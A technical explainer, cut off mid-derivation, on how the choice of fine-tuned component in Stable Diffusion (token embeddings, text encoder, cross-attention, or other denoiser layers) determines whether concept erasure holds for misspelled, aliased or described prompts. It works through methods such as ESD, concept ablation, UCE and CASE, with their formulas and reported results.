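# How the fine-tuned component determines whether concept erasure extends to unseen prompts

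## Which parts of an image generator can be edited, and which prompts count as unseen?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character, a real person or nudity. Image generators are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures scraped from the web, some of them copyrighted or explicit. Filtering the collection and retraining takes a lot of computing and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

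Erasure starts from the finished model and retrains some of its weights for a short while. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, needed about five minutes per concept. The developer picks a target concept, say Van Gogh's style, and usually trains on prompts that contain its name. People who use the model afterwards type whatever they like, including misspellings, nicknames and descriptions that never mention Van Gogh. Whether the erasure still holds for them depends on several things, and one candidate is the part of the generator that the developer retrained. (Prompts that an attacker optimizes by computer to bring a concept back are a separate subject.)

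### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the open model that both papers edit, generates images from prompts such as "a wheat field by Van Gogh". CompVis' official release, *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, keeps the tokenizer, text encoder, denoiser and image autoencoder in separate folders, so a developer can retrain one of them without changing the others.

First, the tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. It needs only a vocabulary and a list of merge rules, both stored as ordinary files in *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, Hugging Face's copy of the release. The rules join letters into longer and longer pieces. A common word usually becomes a single token, while a rare or misspelled one tends to become several.

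The model then uses each token number to look up a vector, which is one row of the token-embedding table. Context has no effect at this stage, so the token for "van" gets the same vector whether the prompt is about a painter or a delivery vehicle.

Each token's representation gains context in the text encoder, the network that turns the whole prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with pictures. The encoder's layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "Gogh" also reflects the words before it. The model card CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1* describes this encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that the makers of Stable Diffusion left it unchanged while they trained the denoiser.

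The denoiser, a type of network known as a U-Net, begins with random noise in a compressed image space and removes some of it at each step. The prompt reaches it through its cross-attention layers. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write the operation out. With c for the text vectors and f for the image features at that point in the network, a layer computes

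Q = f·W_Q, K = c·W_K, V = c·W_V

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)·V

where d is the length of a key vector. The queries Q come from the picture, the keys K and values V from the text. How well a query matches a key sets how much a given spot in the picture takes from a given token, and the value is what it takes. Two matrices, W_K and W_V, therefore handle everything the prompt contributes at that layer.

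The rest of the denoiser does not receive the text directly. It includes convolutions, layers that process the time step, and self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information. These layers still hold a good deal of visual knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compared how two similar car pictures were generated, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was present, while self-attention contributed in both cases.

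At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and a formula combines the two noise predictions. The name for this is classifier-free guidance. Writing e(x, c, t) for the prediction on noisy image x at time t with prompt c, and e(x, t) for the prediction with the empty prompt, the combined prediction is

e(x, t) + α[e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)]

The bracket is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale α multiplies that change. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, at α = 1 the formula returns the plain prompted prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. This works only if the model has also been trained to predict without text, so developers drop the prompt at random during the original training, as Seoul National University's lecture slides *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) explain. Gandikota and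 colleagues generated their test images at α = 7.5. After the last step, a decoder turns the compressed result into pixels.

### Five places for an edit

An erasure method can intervene at five points along this route. Kumari and colleagues tried three of them in one study, and Gandikota and colleagues built Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) mainly around two.

| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
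| Token-embedding edit | Only the input vectors for particular tokens | The "Embedding" variant of Kumari and colleagues |
| Encoder-weight edit | Layers inside the text encoder, which every prompt passes through | Few-shot Unlearning, which retrains the encoder's MLP and final self-attention layers |
| Cross-attention edit | Only cross-attention weights, often just W_K and W_V | ESD-x; the "Cross-Attention" variant of Kumari and colleagues |
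| Non-cross-attention edit | Every denoiser layer except cross-attention | ESD-u |
| Full-denoiser edit | All denoiser weights | The "Full Weights" variant of Kumari and colleagues |

The literature does not use these names consistently, and two of the muddles can reverse the meaning of a result.

Xie and colleagues use the category "text encoder level" for methods that retrain the encoder's layers, methods that add modules to it, and methods that shift the vectors of individual tokens without changing any model parameter. Changing the vector for "Gogh" affects prompts that contain that token, while changing a layer inside the encoder can affect any prompt. A claim that "text-encoder edits" generalize well or badly is therefore hard to use without knowing which kind was tested.

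On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues define ESD-u as fine-tuning all U-Net layers except cross-attention. The "u" stands for "unconditional", though readers could easily take it to mean the whole U-Net. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes ESD less precisely, as tuning either cross-attention or "non-attention modules". That description would also exclude self-attention, which ESD-u does retrain.

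Two "cross-attention edits" can train different weights. In Hugging Face's *train-esd-class.py*, an adapted copy of the ESD training script, the cross-attention option trains every weight in those layers, including the queries, whereas Kumari and colleagues retrain only the key and value matrices. The script's "noxattn" option skips cross-attention and also the time-embedding and output layers, while its "full" option trains everything. The label "ESD" alone doesn't show which weights were trained, since diffengine, a software library with a version of ESD for the larger Stable Diffusion XL, defaults to "full".

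### Two training objectives

An erasure method has to specify both which weights to update and what they should learn. For the second choice, most of the experiments on generalization use one of two options or a variation on them.

ESD pushes the model away from a concept c. Gandikota and colleagues start from the idea that ESD should reduce the probability of an image x more when the original model associates x more strongly with c.

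P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with a ratio of P_old(x | c) to P_old(x), up to a constant. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the ratios into differences, and in a diffusion model each of these gradients corresponds to a noise prediction. The result is a training target. Given the prompt c, the edited model should predict

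e(x, t) − η[e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)]

where every e comes from a frozen copy of the original. The bracket is the one from the guidance formula, now with a minus sign. Suppose training hits this target exactly at η = 1 and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged. Guidance at α = 7.5 then yields e(x, t) − 7.5[e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)], so the name "Van Gogh" steers the picture away from Van Gogh as hard as it once steered toward him.

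ESD trains only on images that the model generates itself. At each step, the model being edited produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in that image with and without the name. Training then adjusts the chosen weights so that the edited model's prediction moves toward a target computed from those two predictions. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one image each.

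Concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, pulls the model toward a replacement. The developer supplies an anchor concept, something broader that the model should draw instead, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh painting" or "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". Training then minimizes

w(t) · ‖ e(x, anchor prompt, t) − e_new(x, target prompt, t) ‖

averaged over images, noise and time steps, with w(t) a weight that depends on the step. In principle the anchor prediction comes from the original model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues compute it with the model under edit and block the training signal on that side, so that only the response to the target prompt gets pulled. They also tried a simpler version that pairs the target prompt with a picture of the anchor concept and applies the ordinary diffusion loss. It converged more slowly and did no better, and they dropped it for the later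 experiments.

Concept ablation and ESD also use different training material. Concept ablation uses 1,000 pictures that the original model generated from 200 anchor prompts. For a style, the target prompts are those same prompts with "in the style of Van Gogh" or a similar phrase added, so the noisy images used in the loss are ordinary paintings with noise added. In ESD, they are partly generated Van Goghs, at least early in training, and the only text is the artist's name. An ESD model and an ablated model therefore differ in more than the location of the edit, even when both papers use the term "cross-attention".

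### Four kinds of unseen prompt

An unseen prompt refers to the concept in words that did not occur in erasure training. The rest of the prompt mostly doesn't matter. If it did, nearly every prompt would count as unseen for ESD, which may train on nothing longer than "Van Gogh". So if a developer erases Van Gogh's style by training on his name, a new prompt that contains his name generally doesn't count as unseen.

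A person would read a misspelled prompt, such as Kim and Qi's example "cypresses by Van Gog", as the same request, but the tokenizer may turn it into quite different tokens. Kumari and colleagues found that their token-embedding edit was less robust to such misspellings than their cross-attention edit.

A synonym or alias is another name for the same thing. Van Gogh signed his canvases "Vincent", so the prompt "a wheat field by Vincent" uses an alias. Objects and people other than painters have more synonyms and aliases, such as stage names and foreign-language names.

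A description identifies a concept by facts about it instead of its name. For example, "Thick swirling brushstrokes, a village under a night sky, by a Dutch post-impressionist" describes Van Gogh's style. A painting's title can also identify the concept. After ablating Van Gogh, Kumari and colleagues could still generate his best-known picture by asking for a "starry night painting". Descriptions overlap with aliases. Gandikota and colleagues' list of phrases for the Eiffel Tower includes both "Parisian Iron Lady", a nickname, and "Famous Tower in Paris", a description. ESD-x and ESD-u also differ on descriptions, since ESD's inventors meant ESD-u for concepts that appear without being named.

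A new combination pairs the concept with things absent from training. An example is "an astronaut's spacesuit decorated in the style of Van Gogh", when all the training prompts asked for ordinary paintings. This stretches the definition of an unseen prompt a little, because the name may be familiar from training. It still counts because the full phrase expressing the concept is new, and because a model that has learned to produce plain landscapes for "Van Gogh" prompts has not necessarily learned to remove the style from a spacesuit.

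Much of the main evidence in this field involves none of the four. All ten prompts that Kumari and colleagues used to score the removal of Van Gogh contain the words "Van Gogh". Gandikota and colleagues trained their object erasers on the class name and tested them with "an image of a [class name]". Such tests show that the training took effect, but they provide very little evidence about generalization, the extent to which erasure holds on unseen prompts for the same concept.

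### What the scores measure

For objects, the usual test is an image classifier. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures per class and counted how often a standard ImageNet classifier's top prediction was that class. Kim and Qi similarly define an "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of pictures in which the classifier still detects the erased concept, so despite the name, a lower rate means a more successful erasure.

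Styles and characters often lack a ready-made classifier, so researchers use CLIP, which can compare a picture with a text. The CLIP score measures how similar a picture is to the name of the target concept, and CLIP accuracy measures how often pictures match the target better than the anchor. On both, lower means better erasure. Erasure doesn't necessarily bring the CLIP score close to zero, though. After Kumari and colleagues ablated Grumpy Cat, pictures from Grumpy Cat prompts still scored around 0.64 or 0.65 against that name, presumably because an ordinary cat looks a lot like Grumpy Cat. Papers also use the CLIP score to check whether the model follows prompts in general, and there higher is better. Raw CLIP scores are mostly not comparable between papers because the scales differ. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, report 0.159 for the unedited model on everyday captions.

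To measure nudity, researchers run a detector such as NudeNet on the images and count the exposed body parts it finds. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that the detector had a higher false positive rate for male genitalia, and they checked those cases by hand.

These numbers mean little without the baseline rate, which is how often the unedited model draws the concept from the same prompt. Erasure with ESD-u reduced the share of pictures in which the classifier recognized a cassette player from 15.6% to 0.6%. For the French horn, the share fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, a much larger drop to a similar final rate. The baseline also matters for the nudity count. ESD-u cut the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134 out of 4,703, a reduction of 83%. Reporting that 97% of the edited model's pictures were clean would exaggerate the effect, because about 83% were clean before the edit.

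The baseline matters even more with unseen prompts, because odd wording often fails on the original model too. If unedited Stable Diffusion does not produce Van Gogh's style for "a wheat field by Vincent", then a plain wheat field after erasure is no evidence of generalization. Gandikota and colleagues do give the baseline in their Eiffel Tower experiment, where they erased paraphrases one at a time and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures and the edited models in 38 on average. Erasure therefore roughly halved the rate, a much weaker effect than "62 of 100 pictures had no tower" would suggest without the baseline.

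The other missing measure is specificity, which is how well related concepts that should stay survive. Without it, a model that outputs only static would count as having erased Van Gogh perfectly, under every spelling. Kumari and colleagues tested a method that simply maximizes the training error on the target concept, and with longer training its images dissolved into noise. Milder damage is common. Across the ten object classes, ESD-u lowered average accuracy from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the nine classes it should have left alone. Raising η increased both erasure and damage. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

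To test whether an edit that erases Van Gogh also covers "Van Gog" and "Vincent" but leaves Monet intact, an evaluation has to include Monet. Many papers check for collateral damage with FID, a measure of how closely a batch of generated pictures resembles a batch of real ones, on everyday captions from the COCO dataset. Those captions seldom mention anything close to the target. The models of Kumari and colleagues had an average FID of 16.99, only slightly worse than the original model's 16.35 (lower is better), but their samples show some deterioration in Monet after they ablated Van Gogh.

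## Why would the place of an edit decide which prompts it affects?

Editing a weight changes the generated image only if the old and new weights process their input differently, and that input depends on where the weight is in the model. The token-embedding table receives token numbers, the cross-attention matrices receive vectors for words in context, and the self-attention layers receive features of a partly generated image. "A wheat field by Van Gogh" and "a wheat field by Vincent" use different tokens for the artist's name. Their text vectors may still be similar, and if the unedited model knows the alias, the two prompts lead to much the same image features. Training on "Van Gogh" could therefore have no effect on the "Vincent" prompt if it edits the token embeddings, but a large effect if it edits the attention layers.

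### What each edit responds to

A token-embedding edit affects only prompts that contain an edited token. For any other prompt, the text encoder receives the same input as before, so the same starting noise produces the same picture. Changing the embedding for "Gogh" has no effect on "a wheat field by Vincent", however long the developer trains it. The edit also affects every prompt that contains the token, so changing the embedding for "van" would alter pictures of delivery vans.

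An edit to the encoder's weights has no sharp boundary between the prompts it affects and those it doesn't, because every prompt passes through the edited layer. Inside the encoder, each token has an internal state, a vector that the layers update in turn. The more a prompt's internal states resemble those that reached the edited layer during training on "Van Gogh", the more the edit changes the result for that prompt. Later encoder layers also mix tokens, so an altered state at one token can alter the vectors of the tokens after it.

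A cross-attention edit takes effect after the encoder has finished. W_K and W_V receive only the encoder's output vectors, so a prompt's spelling matters only through its effect on those vectors. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, who developed ESD, call the cross-attention weights "a gateway to the prompt". The edit changes an alias much as it changes "Van Gogh" if their vectors are nearly the same, but it mostly misses a description with a very different vector, even if the unedited denoiser would have produced a Van Gogh-style image from that description.

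A non-cross-attention edit works on image features, so it takes effect when the partly formed picture resembles the concept, whatever the prompt. When the ESD developers compared the two methods, erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures almost unchanged. They therefore recommended ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for concepts such as nudity.

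The effect of an edit outside cross-attention still depends partly on the prompt's wording. Cross-attention adds its output to the image features, so some information about the prompt reaches every later layer. In the first denoising steps, the image is still nearly all noise, and this information accounts for most of the difference between one prompt's features and another's.

### How far a cross-attention edit reaches

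For cross-attention, a short calculation gives the share of the change that an unseen prompt receives. Let c be the text vector of the target concept and W the value matrix (the key matrix works the same way). The original model computes the value v = Wc. The developer wants it to compute v* instead, the value that belongs to the anchor concept, say "painting". Many changes ΔW would achieve this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

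ΔW = (v* − v)cᵀ / |c|²

where cᵀ is c written as a row. Multiplying ΔW by c gives v* − v, as required. Any other solution equals this one plus a matrix that maps c to zero, and the extra part makes the edit larger without helping to erase anything.

Now take a prompt with a different vector c′. Its value changes by

ΔW c′ = (v* − v) · (c · c′) / |c|²

The unseen prompt gets the same change as the target, scaled by the fraction (c · c′)/|c|². The anchor determines the direction of the change but doesn't affect the fraction.

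As a made-up example, suppose all vectors have length 1, so that c · c′ is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. A synonym with c · c′ = 0.85 receives 85% of the change, and a description with c · c′ = 0.5 receives 50%. But if Monet's vector p has c · p = 0.8, Monet receives 80%, nearly as much as the synonym.

To protect Monet, the developer can require that ΔW p = 0. The smallest edit then uses only the part of c that is at right angles to p, which is u = c − 0.8p. Its squared length is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the edit becomes

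ΔW = (v* − v)uᵀ / 0.36

so that an unseen prompt receives the fraction

(c′ · c − 0.8 c′ · p) / 0.36

If the synonym has similarity 0.8 to Monet, its share falls to (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36, or 58%. For a description with similarity 0.5 to Monet, the share falls to (0.5 − 0.4)/0.36, or 28%. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for any number of protected concepts.

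Protecting Monet reduces a vector's share of the edit only if the vector resembles Monet more than its similarity to Van Gogh implies. The synonym's similarity to Van Gogh alone implies a similarity of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to Monet, and at 0.68 its share would have stayed at 85%. Its actual similarity to Monet is higher, so it loses 27 points. A vector that resembles Monet less can receive more than the full change. With similarity 0.6 to Van Gogh and 0.2 to Monet, the share is 122%. Protecting one neighbor therefore tends to strengthen the edit on prompts that resemble the target in ways the neighbor doesn't.

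These fractions describe values inside one layer and don't directly predict how often the model produces an image in Van Gogh's style. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, the changed keys also alter which tokens influence each part of the image, and guidance magnifies the result. A 58% change could remove the style entirely or leave it easy to recognize.

ESD-x and concept ablation train by many small gradient steps instead of using this formula, but a looser form of the same restriction applies. Each plain gradient step on W_V adds terms that are each an error vector times a training prompt's text vector written as a row. A text vector at right angles to all the training vectors would therefore get the same value as before, after any number of steps. The rule is only approximate for ESD because it uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately.

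### The closed-form version

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) puts this calculation to practical use. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new key and value matrices directly, without any training, in under a minute. UCE minimizes

Σ ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + Σ ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and moves each toward its anchor's output. For an artist such as Kelly McKernan, the anchor is "art". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve and penalizes any change in their output. Setting the derivative to zero gives

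W = (Σ v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors together span the whole text space. To guarantee that, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues add every coordinate direction as an extra thing to preserve. In effect this adds a penalty λ on the overall size of the edit, which Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write out as a separate term. With one target and no named concept to preserve, the solution is

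ΔW = (v* − v)cᵀ / (|c|² + λ)

This is the smallest edit from before, scaled down slightly. With Monet on the preserve list, UCE partially protects it, because the method trades the errors off against each other. The table uses the same illustrative vectors.

| Prompt | Similarity to Van Gogh | Similarity to Monet | Share of change, no protection | Share, Monet held fixed | Share, UCE with λ = 0.1 |
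|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 1 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Synonym | 0.85 | 0.8 | 85% | 58% | 52% |
| Description | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 28% | 26% |
| Monet | 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 0% | 14% |

In this example, UCE erases Van Gogh incompletely and disturbs Monet a little. Zhang and colleagues prove that a least-squares solution like UCE's disturbs a preserved concept whenever that concept is correlated with the target in a certain sense. Their own edit is also linear, but it leaves the preserved concepts' outputs exactly unchanged, as in the column with Monet held fixed.

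UCE also provides a rough test of the idea that cross-attention edits depend on the words. On the ten object classes from ESD's own test, UCE lowered the average recognition rate for the erased class to 2.6%, compared with ESD-u's 12.6%. On nudity the order reversed. UCE reduced the number of flagged pictures by 49% and ESD-u by 64%, on a prompt set in which many prompts don't mention nudity at all. UCE performed about as well there as ESD-x, which also edits cross-attention. The reversal is what one would expect if cross-attention edits respond to words and ESD-u responds to images. It isn't a clean test, since UCE and ESD-u also have different objectives and nudity differs from a French horn in more than how prompts refer to it. (One passage of the UCE paper describes ESD-u as training only the cross-attention layers, which is the wrong way round. A later passage has it right.)

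### Where the encoder puts a concept

The derivation treats the target concept as a single vector, but Stable Diffusion's encoder always outputs 77 vectors because the tokenizer adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the prompt to that length. "A wheat field by Van Gogh" fills fewer than ten positions, and padding fills the remaining seventy or so.

The encoder's attention runs in one direction, so each token takes up information only from itself and the tokens before it. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the encoder doesn't exclude padding from attention, so the padding vectors also take up information from the words. In "a wheat field by Van Gogh", the vector for "wheat" can't contain information about the painter, but the vectors for the end marker and all the padding can. In "a Van Gogh painting of a wheat field", the vectors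 for the words after the name can contain it too. The start marker comes before every other token, so its vector is the same in every prompt.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *MACE* that Stable Diffusion can draw a concept from this leftover information alone. They replaced the output vector of the word "puppy" in a prompt with that of the final end marker, and the model still drew a puppy.

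Other experiments suggest that the end marker contains most of the information the denoiser needs. In *Padding Tone* (2025), pictures made with only the end marker's vector intact had a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 in the larger Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 0.34. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) describes a similar test that replaced either the words' vectors or the end marker's with zeros or random noise. Pictures matched the prompt considerably better when the end marker was kept than when the words were.

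Experiments in *Uncovering the Text Embedding* seem to contradict this. Blocking the words' vectors changed the image a lot, while blocking the same number of padding vectors had almost no effect. Redundancy probably explains the difference. If dozens of padding vectors contain similar information, blocking five of them leaves that information available in the rest. They aren't exact copies, though, as *STEDiff* (2026) finds that later padding vectors drift away from the first end marker, faster for complicated prompts than for simple ones. It also cites earlier work in which the padding vectors were too entangled to change one concept without changing others.

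When a name has several tokens, UCE fits its edit to the vector of the last one. The end marker and padding then change only as far as their own vectors resemble that one, so some of Van Gogh's style may still appear even when the prompt names him. Lu and colleagues designed their erasure method, MACE, to address this problem. To erase "airplane", they first adjust W_K and W_V so that the surrounding words get the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". They leave the keys and values of "airplane" itself alone at this stage. They then train a small add-on to the same matrices that reduces attention to the name's tokens in the part of the image where the airplane would appear.

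The spread of information may also help an edit reach unseen prompts. CLIP's training matched the end marker's vector with the picture the caption describes, so two phrases for the same picture should have similar end-marker vectors even if they share no words. A cross-attention edit fitted to that vector might cover "Vincent" or a description of the swirling brushwork better than one fitted to "Gogh". But the same vector also represents the wheat field, so the edit would affect other prompts about wheat fields.

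Training W_V by gradient steps, as ESD-x does, usually changes its output for every vector in the training prompt, including the start marker. Every later prompt contains that same start-marker vector, so ESD-x can also affect prompts that have nothing else in common with "Van Gogh".

### How cross-attention stores concepts

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the size of c · p, so it helps to know whether related concepts overlap in the weights. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined this in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They combined each value matrix with the output matrix that follows it and split the product into components by singular value decomposition. Each component responds to one direction in text space and adds one direction to the image features. They then compared pairs of prompts,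 such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and ranked all components by how much their contribution changed.

Removing the top 15–20% of components erased the concept, while removing more than 30% could damage pictures in general. When Bae and colleagues kept only the top components for a style, the model produced brushwork without a scene. When they kept only those for nudity, it produced whole human figures. The top components for different concepts mostly differed, but Van Gogh's partly overlapped with Monet's.

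Bae and colleagues describe these sets as low-dimensional, but 15–20% of all components is a lot for one painter. A model that can depict thousands of concepts must use many components for several of them. This fits the worked example's assumption that an edit for Van Gogh also changes images in Monet's style unless the developer prevents it.

Storage also seems to affect how well an edit works on larger models. Novello and Tonello tested UCE on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. After UCE erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for his name fell only from 33.81 to 33.56. They think the erasure was weak because UCE makes the smallest possible edit, which spreads tiny changes over a large matrix. But in the formula, the smallest edit maps c exactly to v* whatever the size of the matrix. The result could also be explained by information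 about the name in the padding, which a last-token edit mostly leaves in place. Their own method, which tends to make fewer and larger changes, lowered the score to 30.00. It also lowered Picasso's score from 34.06 to 27.85, a bigger drop than Van Gogh's, so part of the stronger erasure came from a less specific edit.

How a developer represents the concept also matters. *ACE* (2025) notes that blocking the keys and values of the tokens in the concept's name fails when other words bring up the concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) looks for a representation that covers more wordings. The text vectors stay the same throughout generation, but the output of a cross-attention layer also depends on the queries, and therefore on the partly formed image.

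They described each target concept with six short prompts and extracted its main directions twice, once from the text vectors and once from the cross-attention outputs. They trained a simple classifier on each set of directions to distinguish the target from related concepts, then tested both classifiers on more varied prompts for the target. On average, the classifier built on cross-attention outputs recognized about five times as many of these prompts as the one built on text vectors. Recall doesn't measure how often a classifier flags the wrong artist, so the images generated after an edit are better evidence.

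Moon and colleagues' erasure method, CASE, removes the directions found in the cross-attention outputs. The earlier method CURE uses a very similar formula to remove directions found in text vectors. Both change only W_K and W_V. The next table shows how often detectors found the target across 10,000 variously worded prompts per concept.

| Category | Unedited model | CURE | CASE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
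| Artistic styles | 65.5% | 42.7% | 20.7% | 37.2% |
| Cartoon characters | 85.5% | 46.3% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 0.2% |

CASE erased far more than CURE, and the two preserved related concepts about equally well (around 60% for CASE and 58–59% for CURE, compared with 62–66% in the unedited model). Two edits to the same matrices can therefore differ greatly in how many prompts they affect. CASE affects more because its condition applies to the matrices' output. If a new prompt's vector produces the same kind of value as "Van Gogh", CASE removes that part of the value, even when the two text vectors point in rather different directions.

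An edit built from text vectors can still be strong. UCE nearly eliminated characters and celebrities, although it preserved only 47–48% of their neighbors, and only 14% of neighbors for styles. These prompts vary the wording but don't necessarily omit the name. The abstract of an earlier version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, reports that paraphrases without the name consistently bypass closed-form edits built from short prompts that include it.

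*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) also starts from how words affect the picture. The method ranks each word in the encoder's vocabulary by how similarly it and the target steer the denoiser, measured by the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. A second check removes words that are merely broad. When the target is "apple", it keeps "fruit" off the erase list because pictures of fruit don't consistently contain apples. The method then subtracts from the erase directions whatever they share with the concepts to retain, as the protected edit in the worked example does.

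### What the loss leaves open

A full-denoiser edit changes both the cross-attention matrices and the layers that process image features. In principle, it could erase Van Gogh's brushwork itself, so that no wording would bring it back, but training may not do this. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic loss that underlies several erasure methods. This loss closely resembles concept ablation's, with a neutral prompt such as "a photo" as the anchor, and is averaged over only the target prompts. If every target prompt contains "Van Gogh", the loss includes no other wording for his style.

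Suppose some change to W_K and W_V alone brings this loss to zero. A full-denoiser edit can also reach zero by making the same change and leaving all other weights as they were. A model that can no longer generate swirling brushstrokes might reach zero too. Its loss would then equal that of the model with only W_K and W_V changed, although only the latter still generates a Van Gogh for "Vincent". Their losses would differ only if training included a prompt with different wording.

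ESD-u has a similar ambiguity, even though it doesn't edit cross-attention. Its training images are partly formed Van Goghs that are always paired with his name, and the image features contain a trace of that name. The edited layers can learn to respond to the brushwork, the trace, or both. Adding a preservation term can favor the trace. If "Monet" must still produce the same pictures, changing features that both painters share raises the loss, while a change tied to Van Gogh's name doesn't.

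In practice, the effect of an edit spreads beyond the prompts in the loss. Bui and colleagues generated 200 pictures per concept before and after an erasure and scored how well they matched the concept's name. Erasing "nudity" mostly affected "naked", "men", "women" and "person". Erasing "garbage truck" lowered the scores for "boat", "car" and "bus" but hardly affected "a photo" or unrelated words. The erasure loss contained none of these other vehicles, so the damage to them must have come through weights they share with garbage trucks.

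## Does erasure survive a misspelled name?

One wrong letter can undo an erasure made by editing token embeddings. The edit changes the vectors for particular tokens, and a misspelled name usually contains different tokens.

### What one letter does to the tokens

A personal wiki page titled *CLIP* gives two examples of the CLIP tokenizer's output. Each word in "A painting of a cat" becomes one token (320, 3086, 539, 320 and 2368), and the sequence sits between a start marker (49406) and an end marker (49407). The unfamiliar word "bozuman" becomes three tokens (647, 4091 and 786).

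The text encoder receives only these numbers, which contain no information about spelling. The tokenizer marks the last letter of each word before it starts joining letters, so 2368 represents "cat" only at the end of a word. In "catt", the first three letters are no longer at the end, so the tokenizer has to build the word from pieces other than 2368.

Kumari and colleagues illustrate their misspelling test with "Van Gough" and "Nemoo". A token for the whole word "Nemo" doesn't match "Nemoo", because the word no longer ends after the first "o". A token for "Gogh" doesn't match "Gough", because the added "u" separates its letters. An edit to the row for "Gogh" alone would therefore leave "a wheat field by Van Gough" unchanged, but an edit that also changed the row for "van" would still have some effect, because "Van" keeps its token.

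Most of the CLIP encoders tested in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) ignore capitals, so "van gogh" and "Van Gogh" give the same result. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing one letter to make a different word led image generators to draw a different object. If "Nemo" becomes "memo", the unedited model will probably draw a note, leaving nothing to erase.

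### How the encoder can recover the name

A misspelling matters only if the unedited model still draws the concept from it. The original Stable Diffusion produced Van Gogh's style from "Van Gough" and the cartoon fish from "Nemoo", so the encoder's vectors must still contain the concept even though the tokens have changed.

CLIP can still link "Van Gough" to the painter, likely because it was trained on web captions, some of which misspelled his name next to pictures of his paintings. The words "Van" and "painting" in the prompt probably also help narrow down which "Gough" the user means.

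Tran and Rossetto's experiments suggest that CLIP handles typos better than new wording. They took 190 video search queries, altered each one in several ways, and used seven CLIP models to rank about a million video frames against the original and altered queries. Keyboard errors and swapped letters left the rankings relatively similar. Synonyms and paraphrases changed them much more, even though the meaning stayed the same. The rankings generally changed more when the alteration moved the query's vector further.

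This evidence is indirect. Most of the models were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's original encoder. The queries also describe whole scenes, so a typo in one word leaves the other words correct, whereas in "a painting by Van Gough" the typo is in the word that identifies the painter. Tran and Rossetto found that trivial changes, such as an added period, changed the rankings more than the small shift in the vector would suggest, so a nearby vector doesn't guarantee the same picture.

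If the vector does stay close, a cross-attention edit should mostly carry over. In the notation of the previous section, the misspelled name's vector c′ receives the fraction a = (c · c′)/|c|² of the smallest edit's change. The remainder of the vector, r = c′ − a·c, is at right angles to c. Before the edit, the layer computes the value a·v + W r, where v is the value for Van Gogh. After the edit, it computes

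a·v* + W r

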